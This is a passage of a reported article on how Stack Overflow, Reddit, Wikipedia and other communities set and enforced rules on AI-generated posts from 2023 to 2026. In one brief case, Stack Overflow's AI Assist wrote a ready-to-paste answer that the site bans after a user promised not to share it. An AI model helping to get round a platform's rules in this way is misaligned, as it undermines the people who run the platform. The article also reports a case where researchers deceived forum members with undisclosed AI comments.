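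Despite its promise to consult users, the company soon tried to change the voting rules without asking them first. Shortly after the strike began, it had proposed letting anyone with one point of reputation vote, but dropped the idea after objections. According to *How to fix Stack Overflow* (2024), by one of Stack Overflow's 27 elected moderators, the company revived the plan in April 2024 and started an experiment on Stack Overflow, breaking a promise to let sites volunteer. After users protested, it cancelled the experiment within days. The moderator expected more vote fraud, and noted that the company could not have interpreted the results because it had no way of measuring fraud.

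The data dumps caused another dispute in 2024, when the company put new limits on access to them. It described the limits as aimed at commercial users, but people replying to Stack Exchange were angry. The company could cite the 2023 wording, which promised free access to individuals and warned that other terms might apply to companies, while its critics could cite the licence, which allows commercial use.

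### Two academic accounts of the strike

Wu and colleagues studied the public argument over the strike and also conducted 14 interviews. They searched the network's Meta site for posts about the strike, using terms such as "negotiation" and "data dump", and kept those with at least one comment and ten votes. The resulting 15 posts had 194 answers and 1,876 comments. The researchers used this material to plan the interviews. One of them then sorted the messages and transcripts by theme, and two others checked the categories on a sample.

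They trace the lost trust behind the strike to years in which the company made decisions alone and explained them badly. A former community manager told them that the company had become so unclear about what staff could say in public that "I just stopped talking." Others complained that the company had not improved its moderation tools as the network grew. The strike's organisation fits this account, since it relied on channels and software from 2019. *Why I’m signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (2023), a blog post by a former community manager, also fits, since its list of key events starts with the removal of Monica Cellio.

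Some evidence points to the AI policy instead. The letter is almost entirely about AI text, and the strike ended within days of the company accepting a new rule on it. The researchers also recruited partly through a Discord server that moderators had set up during the strike, where they were likely to meet people who remembered the company's past failings. The older grievances probably best explain why moderators did not trust the company to correct the policy on its own, and the policy explains why they struck that June.

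Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping platform governmentality*, ask instead how power works on the sites. They use the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of governmentality, which covers the many ways of steering people's conduct besides giving orders. He distinguished discipline, which means watching individuals and correcting those who depart from a norm, from security, which means measuring rates across a whole population and trying to keep them within acceptable limits. The 2023 dispute fits this distinction quite well, because the company had argued from rates, such as the share of false positives and the weekly loss of people who answered questions, while moderators wanted to judge individual accounts.

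*A Moderator Strike on StackExchange over the Acceptance of AI-Generated Content* (2024) summarises a talk in which Renard presented an early version of the work. The project used discussions on Meta to follow the strike from the open letter through recruitment and negotiation to the settlement. Moderators have authority over users but are subject to the company's rules, and by striking they made it visible that they were working for the platform. In the 2026 article, Renard and colleagues argue that moderators can also use the tools for controlling users to resist the company, and that the settlement strengthened discipline through the confidential heuristics and revised procedures. The moderators regained the power to punish individuals in exchange for accepting a standard that staff could hold them to.

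Wu and colleagues draw on the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that people unhappy with an organisation can complain, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit, and that loyalty makes them more likely to complain first. A strike lies somewhere between the two. To make a company listen without a strike, the researchers recommend binding mechanisms, which are formal commitments that oblige a platform to take its users' views into account, and a credible exit, meaning another site that people could move to.

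The agreement of 2 August contains some commitments of the first kind, but they are weak. The company must wait seven business days and read what moderators write, and can then do as it planned. The agreement also lets moderators vote on whether the company has broken it. Under the provisional figures, at least 20 percent of the 541 moderators would have to vote, and 90 percent of the votes would have to go against the company, or about 97 votes out of 108. The 127 moderators who had signed the letter could have reached this threshold by themselves if no more than 14 others had voted the other way. The company would then have to reverse its action and apologise publicly, but both steps would be left to the company to carry out. A former employee thought the procedure was mostly for show, and expected the damage from the strike to restrain the company more than any vote.

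Some people left Stack Exchange for good in 2023 and moved to Codidact, a question-and-answer site that former moderators and others had set up after the events of 2019. A non-profit foundation owns the site, which treats AI-written text as an abuse of the platform. But Codidact had little traffic, and its few volunteers struggled to coordinate across time zones. Many people who sympathised stayed on Stack Exchange because the questions and the experts were there. One interviewee who had helped to set up a site said that communities fragment rather than migrate.

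## 2024 and 2025: Stack Overflow offers its own AI answers while users' AI answers stay banned

After the strike, moderators went back to removing AI answers under the August 2023 agreement. Meanwhile, the company looked for ways to earn money from AI. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, assigned 40 people to work on the company's own AI features, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*. The company then made deals that let Google and OpenAI use the answers its volunteers had written.

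### The deal with OpenAI

On 6 May 2024 Stack Overflow (2024) announced that OpenAI would get the site's questions and answers through OverflowAPI, a subscription service that supplies them to AI developers. OpenAI would use the material to improve its models and show it in ChatGPT, with credit. Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models to build its own AI features. On Meta, Stack Exchange added that partnerships were "another revenue stream". Neither announcement included a price.

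Readers voted the Meta announcement down to −1065. In the highest-scoring reply, a user asked whether the people who wrote the answers would get credit, as their Creative Commons licence requires. That depends on how a chatbot uses the answers. If developers train a model on them, along with millions of other documents, the text only slightly changes the model's internal settings, and the model keeps no record of where a phrase came from. If software instead searches the site when somebody asks a question and gives the best posts to the model to summarise, it can link to those posts. The press release seemed to promise both uses, but only the search can give credit reliably.

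Stack Overflow's *Defining socially responsible AI* (2024) had already required partners' products built on its data to credit the "highest-relevance posts" behind a summary. This is less than the licence requires, since the author of a slightly less relevant post gets no credit.

In another reply, which had a score of 463, a user argued that people had agreed only to the uses they could reasonably have expected when they posted, and that nobody could have foreseen language models. Others usually answered that the licence had always allowed commercial use. One commenter added that contributors had been building a library for other people all along, and that the deal did not change that.

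Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity gain, community strain*, studied the replies to four company posts about AI, including the announcements of the Google and OpenAI deals. They analysed 81 of the 328 replies and comments in detail, choosing those by users with more than 1,000 points. Of the reactions about credit, 98 percent were negative, as were 99 percent of those about payment. "We are literally curating Google's data set for free", one user wrote. The percentages leave out neutral reactions, and people who did not mind the deals had little reason to comment, so they reflect the views of critics better than those of the site's users as a whole.

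### Users who defaced their answers

Some contributors could not delete their posts, ITPro reported, so they edited them instead, replacing answers with protest messages or gibberish. One user did this to their highest-rated answers, and within an hour moderators had restored the text and suspended the account for seven days. According to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024), the moderators explained that posts belong to a collective work and can be removed only in exceptional cases. A commenter on Meta pointed out that the network had suspended people for mass deletion for years, whatever their motive.

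On Server Fault, the moderator yagmoth555 wrote that staff had told the team to suspend protesters for 30 days on a first offence, without warning, because restoring the answers took so long. A year earlier, the company had stopped moderators from imposing the same penalty for AI text. The difference can be defended because the risk of suspending the wrong person is lower for protesters. A post's edit history records which account changed it, whereas moderators have to infer that somebody used a chatbot.

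Chandrasekar told the Associated Press that the protesters were a small minority, in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. Most of those 100 million only read the site and had nothing to delete. But a few hundred protesters would also be well under one percent of the people writing answers on the network, who numbered about 125,000 a month in 2019. Scholtz and colleagues found that the number of posts moderators restored spiked after the OpenAI announcement, but they could not show that the protest caused it.

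The protest could hardly have kept the answers from AI developers, since the data dumps and the Internet Archive already held copies. It mostly made work for other volunteers, as one user warned at the time. Users who deleted their accounts because they feared losing credit also lost the credit they already had, because the site removes a deleted user's name from their answers.

### Answer Assistant

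In December 2024 a user noticed an account called "Answer Bot" on Web Applications, a small site in the network. Stack Overflow had intended only that site's moderators to see the account. Two months later the company presented the project publicly in *Answer Assistant* (2025) as an experiment for sites whose moderators had agreed to take part.

The software looked for a question that met criteria each site could set, such as its age or whether it already had an answer. A language model then drafted an answer, which only moderators and users with enough reputation could see. The threshold was 50 points, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. These users could edit the draft and vote on whether it was right. If enough of them verified it and its score was above zero, it became public under the bot's name.

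This dealt with half of the moderators' 2022 complaint, because readers never saw unchecked drafts, but volunteers still had to do the checking. If three people each spent ten minutes verifying a draft, that would take half an hour of work, while an expert could perhaps have written an answer in twenty minutes. The approved answer could also be wrong. The programmers whom Kabir and colleagues tested in 2023 missed 39 percent of incorrect answers. If three such people checked a wrong draft independently, all three would approve it about 6 percent of the time, and more often if they all found the same smooth prose convincing.

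A moderator of Web Applications who reviewed the drafts found them long, repetitive and hard to verify, even in subjects the moderator knew well. The bot's task was difficult because it drafted answers to questions that people had left unanswered, sometimes for good reason.

The experiment also did not fit well with the network's own rules. Where a site allows AI text, the poster must name the tool, yet the bot's profile mentioned only the company's "LLM partners". In a Meta question listed in Stack Exchange's *Questions tagged [policy]*, a user accused the bot of breaking every main point of the company's AI policy. Arts & Crafts, one of the three sites in the 2025 trial, had a year earlier been on the company's list of sites that ban AI content, but its moderators had agreed to take part in the trial.

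The company now describes Answer Assistant in the past tense. DevClass had thought a successful trial would probably bring the feature to Stack Overflow, but by then the company was working on something that didn't need volunteers.

### AI Assist

AI Assist is a chatbot that searches Stack Overflow's network of sites before it answers. Stack Overflow introduced it in June 2025 at a separate address, stackoverflow.ai, and built it into the main site on 2 December (Stack Overflow, 2025). Stack Overflow (2025) described the method, called retrieval-augmented generation, in three steps. The software searches the network for posts relevant to the question, then pulls out the best ones, with links to them. A language model then "audits" the material for missing alternatives, poor structure and gaps, and adds its own knowledge where needed.

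If the search finds nothing useful, the model answers without it, as an ordinary chatbot would. Stack Overflow's press release *AI for Developers, by Developers* (2025) calls this an "intelligent fallback" that keeps users from being left without an answer. The tool can also direct users to post their question to the community.

The move in December added saved conversations, links for sharing them, and a panel at the top of the home page for logged-in users. The score of Stack Overflow's (2025) announcement on Meta fell to −363. In the top reply, which had 255 votes, a user noted that that summer's beta announcement was already the 23rd lowest-scoring question of more than 100,000 on the site, and said that programmers who want AI help are better off with a tool inside the code editor, which can see the project. Several people objected that the panel pushed human questions down the page.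 They asked how to turn it off, and Ash Zade, the product manager, replied that there were no plans for a switch. Others were angry that the company had advertised the tool in their inboxes, where they usually find votes and comments on their posts.

Zade answered that the mood on Meta did not reflect how people used AI Assist, and that more than 80 percent of its use had been for technical questions. This is plausible because people who vote on Meta are a small and unusually committed group, but the company's figures are not strong evidence that the tool was popular. It reported 285,000 visitors by December, under 0.3 percent of the 100 million users Chandrasekar had counted the year before (though until then the tool had its own address, which many of them will not have seen). Zade also called the inbox notice a success because 40 percent of recipients clicked on it, but one of them replied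 that they had expected the link to lead to the announcement. Zade explained in a comment that the company could not connect use of the beta to accounts on the main site (Stack Overflow, 2025). It therefore could not have known whether the people who answer questions were using it.

### Whether the ban and the company's tool are consistent

On launch day, a user asked AI Assist how to disable AI Assist. It replied with the site's ban, under which generative AI tools "may not be used to generate content for Stack Overflow". The sentence matches a template in Stack Exchange's *Proposed changes to Help Center articles to include mention of AI-generated content* (2024), published that February for all sites that disallow AI text. The template requires posts to be the user's own work or a properly referenced summary of other people's. The ban was still in force on Stack Overflow in July 2026.

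The template gives three reasons for a ban, and the company's own tool does not satisfy all of them:

| Reason for the ban | AI Assist |
|---|---|
| Askers expect an answer that a human wrote and vetted | Shows human posts first; nobody vets what the model adds |
| Anyone who wanted an AI answer may already have sought one | Offers quotations other chatbots may lack, but its fallback is an ordinary AI answer |
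| AI tools cannot cite their sources to the network's standard | Links to the posts it finds; the model's own additions have no source |

Stack Overflow can fairly distinguish AI Assist from users' AI answers on the question of human authorship, because people who open a chatbot know what they are getting, while people who read an answer under a person's name do not. Another reason given in the template is that AI answers are available elsewhere, so "it does not make sense to provide one here". That reason is harder to reconcile with AI Assist, which provides an AI answer when its search fails.

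Citation should be the tool's strength, and the company said users had praised it. But when one user asked how to attach a function to a single instance of a class in Python, which the site had answered 14 years earlier, AI Assist gave code identical to the accepted answer without a link. When the user asked for a reference, it linked to a post on a different problem. Zade said that the search had found nothing relevant in the first case, and that the company did not want the behaviour in the second. Another user asked how to write a stopwatch function in the programming language Julia and got an unsourced answer, although the question was already on the site. Typing the existing question's exact title did bring it up, which suggests that the weakness was in the search.

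These few cases were chosen by critics, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do show that the fallback can leave authors without the promised credit. If a model learned an answer from Stack Overflow in training and the search misses the original post, the author's work appears without their name.

The template's list omits the best argument that the two policies are consistent. The moderators originally complained about the work of checking pasted answers, and a reply in a private chat adds nothing to their queues and earns nobody reputation. A bad reply still misleads the person who reads it, but it does not stay under a question for years, collecting votes.

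Shared conversations blur this line because each one is a page of AI text at a stackoverflow.com address. One user also found that AI Assist, after the user promised not to share the result, would draw on other people's posts to write the kind of ready-to-paste answer that the site bans.

### Who decides

The two policies also come from different people. Each site's users decide on Meta whether to allow AI text, and community managers add the matching help page once those users reach a consensus. By February 2024 the company had added the version that bans AI text to 25 sites besides Stack Overflow.

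The company alone decides about AI Assist. The 2023 agreement requires it to ask for comments before it settles a software design, but not to follow them. In September 2025 Stack Exchange made the tool's quotations and sources clearer, and said that many of the changes responded to concerns raised on Meta. Neither the comments nor the votes stopped the project. Moderators could keep the Answer Assistant experiment off their site by declining to take part, but Stack Overflow's users could not keep AI Assist off theirs, and could hide it only with an ad blocker.

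### If the answers are mostly right

The ban began with the claim that ChatGPT was wrong too often. The 52 percent error rate that Kabir and colleagues measured in 2023 does not show how often the models of 2025 and 2026 are wrong. Stack Overflow was well placed to supply a newer figure, since it tests models on ProLLM, a set of benchmarks that includes two named after the site. In its launch announcements, the company reported that the tool had gained at least 35 percent in speed, but not what share of its answers were correct. It also said that models fall behind unless developers keep training them on Stack Overflow's newest content, which may well be true, but the company has a financial interest in the claim because it sells that content.

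Suppose a good model answers 90 percent of programming questions correctly. It may still do much worse on the questions posted to Stack Overflow, because people who get a working answer from a chatbot have no need to post. Take 1,000 programmers with one question each, 900 of whom try the model first. It solves the problem for 810 of them, and the other 90 post their questions. The 100 who never tried the model also post, and it would have answered 90 of their questions correctly. The site receives 190 questions, and the model can answer 90 of them, or 47 percent. If only half of the programmers try the model first, the figure is 82 percent. The 47 percent is probably too low, because a different model or a better prompt would correctly answer some of the questions the model failed. But a chatbot's general accuracy will overstate how often a pasted answer is right, and the gap widens as more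 people ask a chatbot first.

Better models also make pasted answers harder to moderate. In 2022 a moderator could check five of an account's fifty answers and almost certainly find a mistake. If only 5 percent of the answers are wrong, a moderator who checks five has a 23 percent chance of finding a mistake, and would need to check about 45 for a 90 percent chance. The fifty answers would still contain two or three errors on average. It is uncertain whether answers people write themselves contain fewer.

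If pasted answers were nearly always right, the template's point that AI answers are available elsewhere would be stronger, because anyone could get a good answer directly from a chatbot. The expectation of a human author does not depend on accuracy, although it will matter less if readers stop caring who wrote the code. Citation is more of an engineering problem, which better search would partly solve.

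Stack Overflow also has a commercial reason, which the help centre does not mention, to keep the ban it had nearly stopped enforcing in 2023. It sells its answers to AI developers as human knowledge, and pasted AI answers would make them less valuable to those buyers. Chandrasekar predicted that the web would fill with machine-written text and that Stack Overflow would remain one of the few places with "truly authentic, original human thought". DevClass cited Rice University research which found that models trained repeatedly on AI output decline in quality or diversity without enough fresh human data. The commercial reason would still apply however much chatbots improved.

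AI Assist is in tension with the same interest. When the tool answers a question in private, nobody posts the question, so no person writes an answer that the company could license. The number of new questions was already falling steeply, and one user asked under the announcement, "Why, precisely, are we trying to get users to ask fewer questions?"

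## 2023 to 2026: the rules that Reddit, Hacker News, Wikipedia and other communities chose

Volunteers outside the Stack Exchange network had the same trouble with pasted AI text. Reddit is a discussion site made up of hundreds of thousands of communities called subreddits, each with its own topic, rules and volunteer moderators. The company let each subreddit decide what to do about AI. Wikipedia's volunteer editors also write their own policies. Some of these communities banned AI text, some asked people to disclose it, and a few subreddits for AI art accept only AI-generated work.

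### How many subreddits made a rule

Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues collected the published rules of subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024 for *AI Rules?* (2024). They used a language model to classify the rules, after refining its instructions until its labels closely matched their own on samples. Of the 227,737 English-language subreddits they found both times, 1,348 had a rule about AI in 2023 and 2,808 had one in 2024.

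Only 1.2 percent of subreddits had an AI rule at the later date, but most subreddits publish no rules at all. Among those that do, the share with an AI rule rose from 2 to 4 percent. Among the largest 1 percent of subreddits, it rose from 8 to 17 percent.

In the 2024 collection, 55 percent of the rules banned AI content without exceptions, 24 percent banned some of it, and 18 percent required people to disclose it. A few rules did more than one of these. The researchers suspect that many moderators found a plain ban easier than a policy with conditions.

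About 57 percent of the AI rules on Reddit dealt with images or art. Subreddits about celebrities or art made up almost a third of those with an AI rule, but 6 percent of those without one. Question-and-answer subreddits were no more likely than others to have an AI rule. When a rule gave a reason, it was more often low quality or low effort than inaccuracy.

The count probably misses some communities that restrict AI text, because moderators can remove it under a general rule against plagiarism or low-effort posts. The count is also two years old.

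*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of how creative communities discuss AI, found more unusual rules. Some subreddits allow each member one AI-generated post a week, or require labels on AI-generated posts. On r/aianimeart, every submission must be AI-generated. Members of r/aiArt may not question whether somebody made an image with AI.

### Objections that do not depend on accuracy

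For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed fifteen Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023 about why they restricted AI content. They recruited by writing to the moderators of 60 subreddits, mostly very large ones, and through referrals and social media. Together, the fifteen moderated more than 100 subreddits, the largest with over 32 million members. The researchers looked for communities that restricted AI, so the interviews show why some moderators objected to it, but not how common that view was.

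Nine of the fifteen moderators complained about the quality of AI text. Moderators of r/AskHistorians and r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for expert or simple explanations, worried most about false information, and one called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator". Others found AI text vague, repetitive or dull.

Ten moderators also said that their communities existed for people to share things made by people. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive wanted members to explain things in their own words even if a chatbot's explanation was correct, since anyone who just wants the facts can use Google or Wikipedia. On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A moderator there pointed out that nobody can change your view if the view you posted is ChatGPT's. Members of r/WritingPrompts write stories to practise, and they get no practice from pasting in a chatbot's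 story.

These objections, like Stack Overflow's point that askers expect a human author, would still apply if chatbots improved. They are stronger on r/changemyview than on a site for programmers, because working code helps the asker whoever wrote it, but there is no point in arguing with somebody who does not hold the opinion they are defending.

Hacker News is a discussion site for programmers run by the investment firm Y Combinator. Its moderator, Daniel Gackle, wrote in December 2022 that the site had never allowed bots or generated comments and that its rules already covered them. The written guidelines now tell people not to post comments that AI has generated or edited, because the site is for conversation between humans.

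The Reddit moderators disagreed about people who use AI only for help with wording. One from r/AskHistorians thought it would be perfectly acceptable for an expert on German history to write an answer in German and have ChatGPT translate it, because the ideas are the expert's own. The r/WritingPrompts moderators ban any use of AI and rejected the argument that banning ChatGPT was like banning a spellchecker. Their rule is easier to state, but readers are even less able than moderators to tell a translated answer from a generated one.

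### How Reddit's moderators recognise AI posts

Twelve of the fifteen moderators looked for wording or structure they associated with chatbots. Six checked the account's history, for instance to see whether the writing had suddenly changed. Four compared a post with how regular members write, and four relied on knowledge of the subject. For example, a moderator of r/museum, where people share works of art, would be suspicious of a sixteenth-century French painter nobody had heard of.

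Stack Overflow's moderators used much the same signs, but invented details are easier to check in art history than in Python. An expert can look up whether a painter existed in a reference book, while a plausible function may exist in one version of a programming library and not in another.

Six moderators also pasted suspicious posts into online detectors. They knew these were unreliable, and two had noticed that short texts fared worst. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts tested a bot that would have run detectors on every new post, but never put it to use. One tool had flagged every poem. (Poems are short and often follow strict forms, so the result fits the reasons detectors fail on code.)

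Reddit gives every subreddit a tool called Automoderator, which scans new posts for patterns that the subreddit's moderators choose. Some moderators programmed it to pick out posts with typical chatbot phrases. This saves time, but it can find only phrases that somebody has already noticed, and users can delete them before posting.

The main burden on moderators was time. A moderator of r/AskHistorians described having to read all of a suspicious answer that had taken seconds to paste. One from r/explainlikeimfive said that AI posts were far from the most common reason for removals, but called them the most threatening. The team did not want to ban an innocent person, so it sometimes watched an account for a while before acting.

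A moderator of r/changemyview said the team combined several kinds of evidence and always tried to talk to the user. Stack Overflow's moderators had too many suspect posts to do that. Talking to users is fairer, and moderators of a subreddit with a few cases a week have time for it.

The large subreddits also had to deal with organised posting. On r/news, somebody used automated comments to build up the reputation points of a group of accounts, then used those accounts to push a political story. When bots using ChatGPT attacked r/AskHistorians, its volunteer moderators had to ask for help from Reddit's paid staff, who can see technical data about accounts that volunteers cannot.

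Seven moderators thought people posted less AI text after their subreddit announced a rule. They may be right, since many people post it without knowing that others mind. But moderators can notice only the posts that look like AI, so they would see the same drop if people had learned to hide it better. The r/news moderator whose remark gave the study its title said the team removed the obvious cases and had to be missing a lot.

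In 2023 the two moderators of r/changemyview were among the least worried of the fifteen moderators in Lloyd and colleagues' study. Researchers later posted undisclosed AI-generated comments there, and members were outraged when they found out, as Lloyd and colleagues mention in the final version of their paper. The episode suggests that moderators can miss a lot of AI-generated content. But these researchers were skilled and deliberately deceptive, so it is a poor guide to how many ordinary users went unnoticed.

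Most of the fifteen moderators were confident in their methods and did not seem to know that their judgments could be biased, for example against people writing in a second language. Nobody has tested those judgments on posts of known origin. After the 2023 strike, Stack Exchange promised to study its moderators' accuracy, while subreddits rely on their moderators' own impressions.

### AskHistorians and the problem of false accusations

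The r/AskHistorians subreddit has had some of the strictest moderation on Reddit since long before ChatGPT. Answers must be thorough, and moderators remove jokes, links and short replies. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities and is one of the subreddit's moderators, explains why in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). A good answer takes a long time to write, but early answers collect more votes, and Reddit then shows them to more people. Deleting quick answers keeps them from crowding out an expert who is still writing.

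The moderators apply the same reasoning to AI text, since a chatbot can always answer before a historian. A rule based only on quality may not be enough, even though volunteers who know the subject already read the answers, because AI answers imitate the features that moderators used to rely on. They are long, they sound academic, and in 2023 they often came with invented references. Gilbert describes the change: "Before, we spent our time evaluating expertise; now we also evaluate humanity."

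The policy allows some uses of AI and lets people appeal. Moderators also delete any public accusation that somebody is using AI. According to Gilbert, these accusations have become more common and are rarely aimed at actual bots. They often target real experts, including a famous historian who had taken part in the subreddit for years, probably because the experts' long, carefully organised answers look too much like a chatbot's. People learning English, especially in former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities are also accused more often than others.

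Removing accusations protects people from other members, but moderators themselves sometimes ban a real person as a bot. Gilbert admits this and has seen people leave the community because of it. The article does not give the number of wrongful bans or successful appeals, and some of those who left may never have appealed.

Gilbert argues that volunteers are one reason Reddit and Wikipedia have remained mostly human, and cites estimates that about 5 percent of their content is AI-generated, compared with up to 40 percent on LinkedIn. A gap that wide is probably real, though an estimate of 5 percent could be mostly detector errors. Moderation cannot explain the whole gap, because even among the largest subreddits, only 17 percent had an AI rule in late 2024. People on LinkedIn are also often promoting themselves or a business, which gives them more reason to post in bulk.

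Reddit's owners also want its posts to be written by people. In May 2025 the chief executive said that AI content was the worry he heard most often from users and moderators, and that Reddit's value came from its authenticity. Reddit sells its users' posts to OpenAI, so it has the same commercial interest in human writing as Stack Overflow. Unlike Stack Overflow in 2023, it let moderators decide what evidence justified removing a post.

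### Wikipedia's route from deletion to a ban

A Wikipedia article may have dozens of contributors, and readers see their names only if they open the page's history. Editors must support what they write with published sources, so anyone can check a claim without knowing who wrote it.

English Wikipedia restricted AI in steps. By 2025 it did not allow AI-generated images or AI text in the discussions about articles, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a post by Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new editors. Its staff were finding more text with signs of chatbot writing, such as misplaced bold words and bulleted lists. In August 2025 editors agreed to let administrators delete suspected AI-written articles without the usual discussion. They later adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles.

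The quick route is for articles that nobody appears to have checked. Typical signs are a chatbot's remark to its user left in the text, or references to publications that do not exist. Both are quick to confirm. If an article has twenty references and an editor needs half a minute to see whether each publication exists, the check takes ten minutes. Reading the sources to see whether they support the article, at five minutes each, would take an hour and forty minutes. A fake reference is also enough to act against an article whoever wrote it, much as a strong heuristic is enough to act against a post on Stack Exchange.

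The guideline on new articles did not stop anyone from pasting AI paragraphs into existing ones. Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors regarded it as a placeholder. On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a policy that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite any article content. Quartz reported a vote of 40 to 2. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, administrators had been receiving more and more reports about AI, and editors were "being overwhelmed".

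There are two exceptions. Editors may ask a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing, and use some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if they know that language well enough to check the result. Stack Overflow's ban forbids the first use.

The exceptions make sense, but they make the ban harder to enforce. A reviewer sees only the final text. If it reads like a chatbot's, the editor may have generated it, which breaks the policy, or written it and accepted a chatbot's corrections, which does not. Under the guidelines, reviewers should not act on style alone, because some people simply write this way. In practice, reviewers therefore have to find something else wrong, such as a source that does not support the sentence. Enforcement depends largely on the content checks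 Wikipedia always had, but an editor who finds several failures can now remove the rest of the text without checking every line.

The policy's stated reason is that AI text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". That reason would weaken if models came to cite sources accurately. Unlike r/changemyview's rules, the policy does not require human authorship for its own sake. Forty-two people settled the rule, a small number for an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, although the discussion was open to everyone and the result was not close.

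German Wikipedia was both stricter and more divided. In a vote that ended on 15 February 2026, 208 editors (66 percent) supported a ban and 108 opposed it. The ban covers text that a language model has created or edited, in articles and on discussion pages, with partial exemptions for translation and research. Repeat offenders can lose their accounts permanently. The volunteers adopted the ban even though other language editions and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Wikipedia, preferred fewer restrictions, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*.

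### Disclosure, labels and the work they leave

In late 2022 and early 2023, moderators of r/CryptoCurrency, which had 6.7 million members, let people use AI for part of a post if they disclosed it. A moderator told Lloyd and colleagues that many people did not disclose it and that posts got worse overall, so members voted for a ban.

Disclosure fails in this way because readers tend to trust a post less when they know AI wrote it, so somebody posting to win votes or advertise a coin has good reason to keep quiet. Moderators then have to find the undisclosed posts, as they would under a ban. But a disclosure rule gives anyone who uses AI in good faith a permitted way to do it, so moderators need not worry as much about punishing people who meant no harm.

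OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers, has a wiki and a forum that users consult for instructions. The policy text in *Can we ban AI for creating Wiki pages?* allows AI-generated material if a person checks it for accuracy and sources, and if the contributor discloses it when it makes up a substantial part of the text. On the wiki, the note attached to the change should carry the tag "[AI-Generated]". The tag suits a wiki better than a forum because other people go on editing a page for years, and it shows them which changes to check first.

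In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a member of the Python forum argued that the forum's draft disclosure rule would also have covered a user who had copied old Stack Overflow questions without credit. This is a strength because moderators could act on the missing credit without deciding whether a machine or another person wrote the text.

In a second case on the forum, disclosing the use of AI did not prevent an argument. A new user had once posted code for review, which led to a long and useful discussion. Later the user posted code edited with an AI tool and included ChatGPT's suggestions in the replies. Members knew where the material came from, but the thread soon turned into an argument about whether people should use such tools at all. Some of the moderators in the Reddit interviews described similar disputes over AI art, with commenters attacking both the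 people who posted it and those who objected.

The four main kinds of rule leave volunteers with different work:

| Rule | What volunteers have to find out | Who bears the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI text | Whether a person wrote it | People wrongly accused |
| Allow it if disclosed | Whether a post with no disclosure is AI text | People wrongly accused, and honest users whom readers distrust |
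| Allow it with a label or quota | The same, and whether each label or count is right | The same people |
| Judge the content alone | Whether the post is correct and useful | Readers, when a bad post gets through |

Judging posts only by their content avoids accusing anyone of using AI, but it takes the most reading. It works best where volunteers would have read every post closely anyway, as on r/AskHistorians, or where posts are quick to check. The r/AskHistorians moderators still added a rule on AI, which suggests that even very thorough readers found this approach too slow.

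### r/opensource and rules that are easy to check

On 24 October 2026 the moderator Wolvereness announced that r/opensource, Reddit's general community for free and open-source software, would no longer accept any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI", as Zorz (2026) reported in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*. The moderators had stopped trying to separate good uses of AI from bad ones.

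The announcement also set conditions for projects unrelated to AI. A project had to be at least a year old, with an active maintainer, an existing community and roughly three or more contributors. Its author needed a Reddit account at least a year old with a substantial history. Registered non-profit organisations could ask beforehand to skip some of these conditions. Anyone else who tried to post and then asked for an exception would get a permanent ban. Wolvereness connected that rule to an estimated 20 such requests a day, which at five minutes each would take a volunteer about 600 hours a year.

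Moderators can check the age of an account or a project in seconds, and nobody can dispute the result. A program generated over a weekend will fail the test, but so will many others. One user's package no longer qualified because it had only one contributor, although the user had maintained it for nine years without any AI and more than 300 people had marked it as a favourite on GitHub. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* that young teams could not post until they had contributors, and could no longer use the subreddit to find any.

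Stack Overflow's thirty-minute wait between answers was just as easy to enforce, but it only slowed newcomers down and did not keep them out.

The language rule had a similar origin. Wolvereness told people who could not write in English to find another community, because moderators "cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated" posts. The two can look alike, but the moderators dealt with their uncertainty by excluding everyone it affected. Popular AI suggested asking authors for the original text instead, which would have given moderators something to compare but also more messages to read.

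The part of the policy that mentions AI was the hardest to apply. More than a dozen people asked whether it excluded Linux, the best-known open-source project, since its founder, Linus Torvalds, uses AI in his work on it. When somebody asked how moderators would distinguish a program that AI had largely written from one whose author had used AI to look for bugs, Wolvereness replied that there was "no 'objective' way to implement this policy" and that moderators would decide removals at their discretion. Wolvereness later said that Linux was still welcome and that minor uses such as automatic captions might be allowed. Developers of lesser-known projects still could not tell beforehand whether moderators would remove their posts.

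Dan Brown, another moderator, also objected. He said he had learned of the new rules from notifications and saw no sign that anyone had consulted the other moderators. He especially disagreed with the language rule and how Wolvereness had worded it, though he credited Wolvereness with doing most of the difficult work. Members of r/CryptoCurrency and Wikipedia's editors had voted before changing their rules, whereas Wolvereness, an overworked volunteer, had decided for everyone without any company's involvement.

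On 26 October the moderators promised adjustments, but by the next day they had not specified them. Brown resigned the same morning. "Life is too short to be stressing about subreddit moderation drama," he wrote on his own site, danb.me (2026). By then other users had started two rival communities, r/TrueOpenSource and r/OpenSourceAIAllowed.

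## 2025 and 2026: better detectors and the errors that remain

In October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource excluded people who could not write in English, because the moderators could not tell an AI translation from a chatbot's own text. By then, software could recognise text that came entirely from a chatbot far more reliably than the tools Stack Exchange had tested in 2023. It still made more mistakes on short posts than on long ones, and it had trouble with text that a person had written and a chatbot had edited. Both kinds of post are common on forums.

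### The University of Chicago test

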